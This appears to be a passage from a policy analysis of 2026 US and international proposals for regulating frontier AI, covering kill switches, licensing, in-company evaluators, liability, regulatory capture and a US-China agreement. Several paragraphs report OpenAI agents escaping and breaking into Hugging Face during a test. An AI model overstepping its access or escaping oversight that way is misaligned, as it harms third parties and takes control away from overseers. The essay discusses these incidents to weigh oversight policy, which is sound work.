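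The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lawmakers had seemed to drop the idea; in an analysis that ends in June 2026, CSIS found no kill switch in any of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. By October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported one for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). In November, new proposals in California included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories,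 according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Bills that haven't passed by early January will lapse.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not begin until 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. If the act became law in July 2027, most of its duties would start in January 2029.

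The legislation outlined in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) would impose civil penalties for violations. A Senate bill from Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would impose daily penalties that accumulate until the company complies. Daily penalties work well for a missing document, but less well for a break-in that lasts three days. The amount also matters. A penalty of $1 million a day would be less than 1% of the revenue of a company that takes in $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day.

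### What the proposals would repair

The proposals differ in which of the six links between a rule and a company's conduct they would strengthen.

| Proposal | Links it could repair | Links it would leave weak |
|---|---|---|
| Regulating the company as a whole | Coverage of companies and activities | Borders, evidence and penalties |
| Approval before release | Evidence before release, and penalties | Coverage of internal use, and borders |
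| Government evaluators inside companies | Coverage of internal use, and evidence | Borders |
| Liability to third parties | Coverage, competent authority and penalties | Evidence before any harm, and borders |
| International commitments | Borders | Penalties, unless countries pass their own laws |

**Regulating the company.** A law could give a company continuing duties, such as securing its computers and controlling who uses its unreleased models, even when it had no new model to report on. It would then matter less whether an updated model counted as new or whether the company had released it.

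The July version of the FRONTIER Act placed developers in tiers according to their spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, including their affiliates' spending (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Unlike the revenue test in the state laws, this could put a well-funded start-up in a higher tier before it had sold anything. But the bill applied only to developers that had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, so the developer of an efficient model such as DeepSeek's R1 could still fall outside it.

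A law based on spending alone would cover that developer if it spent enough. It might also cover a large retailer that spends billions on product recommendations, so legislators would have to define which spending counts.

**Approval before release.** Under California's SB 53, a company can release a model and the state has to find any breach afterwards. Under licensing, the company has to satisfy the authority before it can release the model. This gives the company a reason to answer the authority's questions quickly, because every week of delay costs it sales.

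In 2025, before this year's incidents, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Department of Energy before powerful models could go on sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

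A licence also requires someone to test the models. The obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that already tests models under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that a federal approval requirement could be enforced only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If CAISI fell behind, officials would have to delay models for no good reason or approve them without a proper check.

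A licence for release wouldn't cover a model that the company kept for itself. The SAFE AI Act addresses this by also requiring tests before internal deployment. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so a rule that applied only from internal deployment onward might not have covered it.

**Evaluators inside the company.** Government officials working inside OpenAI might have noticed that its agents had escaped, or at least learned of it without waiting for a letter from the company. They could also see which tests a developer ran but left out of its report. In September, Schiff called for independent monitors inside AI companies and said the law should require them everywhere (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act use independent verification organisations instead of government testers.

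The SAFE AI Act would go beyond inspection by letting CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they put into development. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research this way. None of the EU or state laws gives an authority such direct control over research.

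**Liability.** The CLAIM Act, also from Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. At present, a company in Hugging Face's position might have to show that OpenAI had been careless, using evidence that OpenAI holds. If the developer were liable for the model's actions, the victim would mainly have to prove what the model did and what damage it caused.

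Victims can sue without waiting for a regulator, and a court doesn't need to know how much compute went into the model. But victims have to find out whose model harmed them, which could be difficult if an agent used stolen credentials. They would also struggle to collect from a foreign developer with no assets in the country.

### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of new powers can point out that states are already suing OpenAI under laws on deception, unfair business practices and public nuisance. These laws have no compute threshold and can cover unreleased models. Courts judge what a company did, so legislators don't have to predict which tests will make sense in three years. Companies also avoid the cost of licensing harmless products. California sued four months after the Hugging Face break-in, much faster than Congress could have created a new regulator.

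That lawsuit is good evidence that older laws can cover frontier companies, though no judge has yet decided whether OpenAI broke them. It also shows the limits of such laws, since California's attorney general says OpenAI is still withholding evidence, and he became involved only after its models had broken into another company.

Liability works best when harms are frequent, affordable and easy to trace, because a company can then estimate what they will cost and take the precautions that are worth the money. It works less well for rare catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it is worth and no payment can bring back people who have died. The limit on what a company can pay matters less for the richest developers. Anthropic's shares began trading in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim and colleagues, so it could probably pay for an accident that caused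 $1 billion in damage. A start-up with a dangerous model might go bankrupt.

The Institute for Security and Technology suggests combining the two approaches. It argues that liability for severe harms, without a blanket exemption for companies that follow the rules, would attach consequences to the other duties. Legislators would still have to turn that principle into a standard courts could apply.

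### Rules that go out of date

A law that specifies tests in detail can require the wrong ones for years. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, warns that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work" (quoted by Capitol Releases). He wants independent verifiers to compete and to be held accountable for real-world outcomes.

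SB 53 supports his warning. Its incident categories arguably didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in, and its compute threshold can exclude efficient models. But both gaps leave out something dangerous, and fewer rules wouldn't have closed them. California would have done better to give a regulator the power to update the law's definitions, as the European Commission can update its compute threshold.

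The SAFE AI Act would leave many details to CAISI, which could change them without a new vote in Congress. The agency could still be slow, and if a standard took a year to write, companies might release several new models before it was finished.

### Costs that favour the largest companies

Suppose testing, audits and paperwork cost every covered developer $5 million a year. That would be 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. Waiting for a licence could hurt the smaller company even more, since it may have only one product and limited savings. The leading companies, which the law was meant to control, could then face less competition.

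Thresholds reduce this problem by exempting most small developers. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so a law could focus on them and exclude hundreds of start-ups. The companies just above a threshold would still carry the heaviest burden relative to their size. Legislators could reduce that burden by charging fees in proportion to revenue and setting a deadline for the regulator's decision.

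Large companies can also benefit by weakening rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is today. One leaked draft doesn't show what every developer wants, but it suggests that legislators should worry as much about companies writing weak rules for themselves as about rules that burden their rivals.

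### Regulators who depend on the companies

An evaluator who works in a company's office every day depends on its staff for explanations and may hope to work there later for much higher pay. The evaluator may also become friendly with the engineers and stop asking awkward questions, while the public assumes that the company is being properly checked.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed inspectors at power plants, and it limits the risk that they grow too close to the operator by moving them after at most seven years. CAISI could rotate its evaluators among the frontier companies more often than that, though each evaluator would need time to learn a new company's systems.

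Private verifiers have a different conflict of interest if companies can choose among them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate mortgage securities and could switch agencies. Many securities with top ratings later collapsed in value. A regulator could avoid this conflict by choosing each company's verifier and paying it from a common fund. The Institute for Security and Technology says that because there are so few laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private market.

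### Government misuse of control over AI

A government can use the power to block a model to punish a company it dislikes. It might delay a release until the company removes answers critical of the president or agrees to a military use it had refused. Government evaluators inside the company could pass commercial secrets or access to a powerful model to other parts of the government.

This concern is hard to dismiss because one court found unconstitutional retaliation in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The SAFE AI Act would give its blocking power to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can fire at will. An independent commission with members from both parties might be safer, but it could take longer to act in an emergency.

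But a government can already misuse more general powers, such as purchasing rules and export controls. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the approach the Trump administration already takes to releases. A statute could at least set criteria, require written reasons and let the company appeal to a judge. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "due process" and would limit the emergency power to models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". These safeguards would restrain an official only if a court could check the evidence quickly.

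### China and an international agreement

Opponents also argue that American companies could lose their lead while they wait for permission. A country with much stronger AI might gain a lasting military and economic advantage, so even a short delay could be harmful. Chatham House, a London think tank, reports that private AI investment reached $110 billion in the United States in 2025, while China's total AI investment was set to grow by 48% to $98 billion. The US lead in spending may therefore be fairly small.

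The strength of this argument depends on the proposal. A six-week test before release delays sales, but the developer can keep training its next model in the meantime. Limits on capability growth would slow the research itself, and a Chinese competitor could use that time to catch up. China also has its own binding AI rules.

The United States could also lose its lead through weak security, since a thief who copies a model's weights avoids most of the expense of training it. Access to chips also affects the lead. According to Hashim and colleagues, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December 2026 over allegations that the company Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China. If the allegations are true, better enforcement of export controls might protect the American lead more than skipping a few weeks of tests.

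An agreement with China could, in principle, let both countries slow down without either falling behind. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this (Office of Rep. George Whitesides).

Chatham House argues that neither the United States nor China would currently accept an enforceable agreement. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has little reason to let other countries do so. China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The United Nations works by consensus, which tends to produce weak agreements. Chatham House thinks a lasting system may emerge only after a crisis, once doing nothing has become worse than cooperating.

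Chatham House described the US government as preferring to shield its industry from any regulation. Since then, the government has restricted access to two Anthropic models and agreed on the White House Accord with six companies, and members of Congress have proposed much stronger controls. But these are all domestic measures, so they fit Chatham House's argument that the United States would rather regulate its own companies than bind itself by treaty. They also don't address China's objection to outside inspections.

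Britain is seeking a looser agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office reported that Andy Burnham had called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, to pursue a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

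G20 agreements are political commitments, and no court can fine a country that breaks one. Both countries might therefore find the compact easier to sign than a treaty, though the independent checks could lead China to object again. Each government could instead inspect its own companies and share the results. This would protect the model weights, but governments would have to trust each other's inspectors.

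Britain would also need its own law to make the compact binding on companies such as Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London. Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill.
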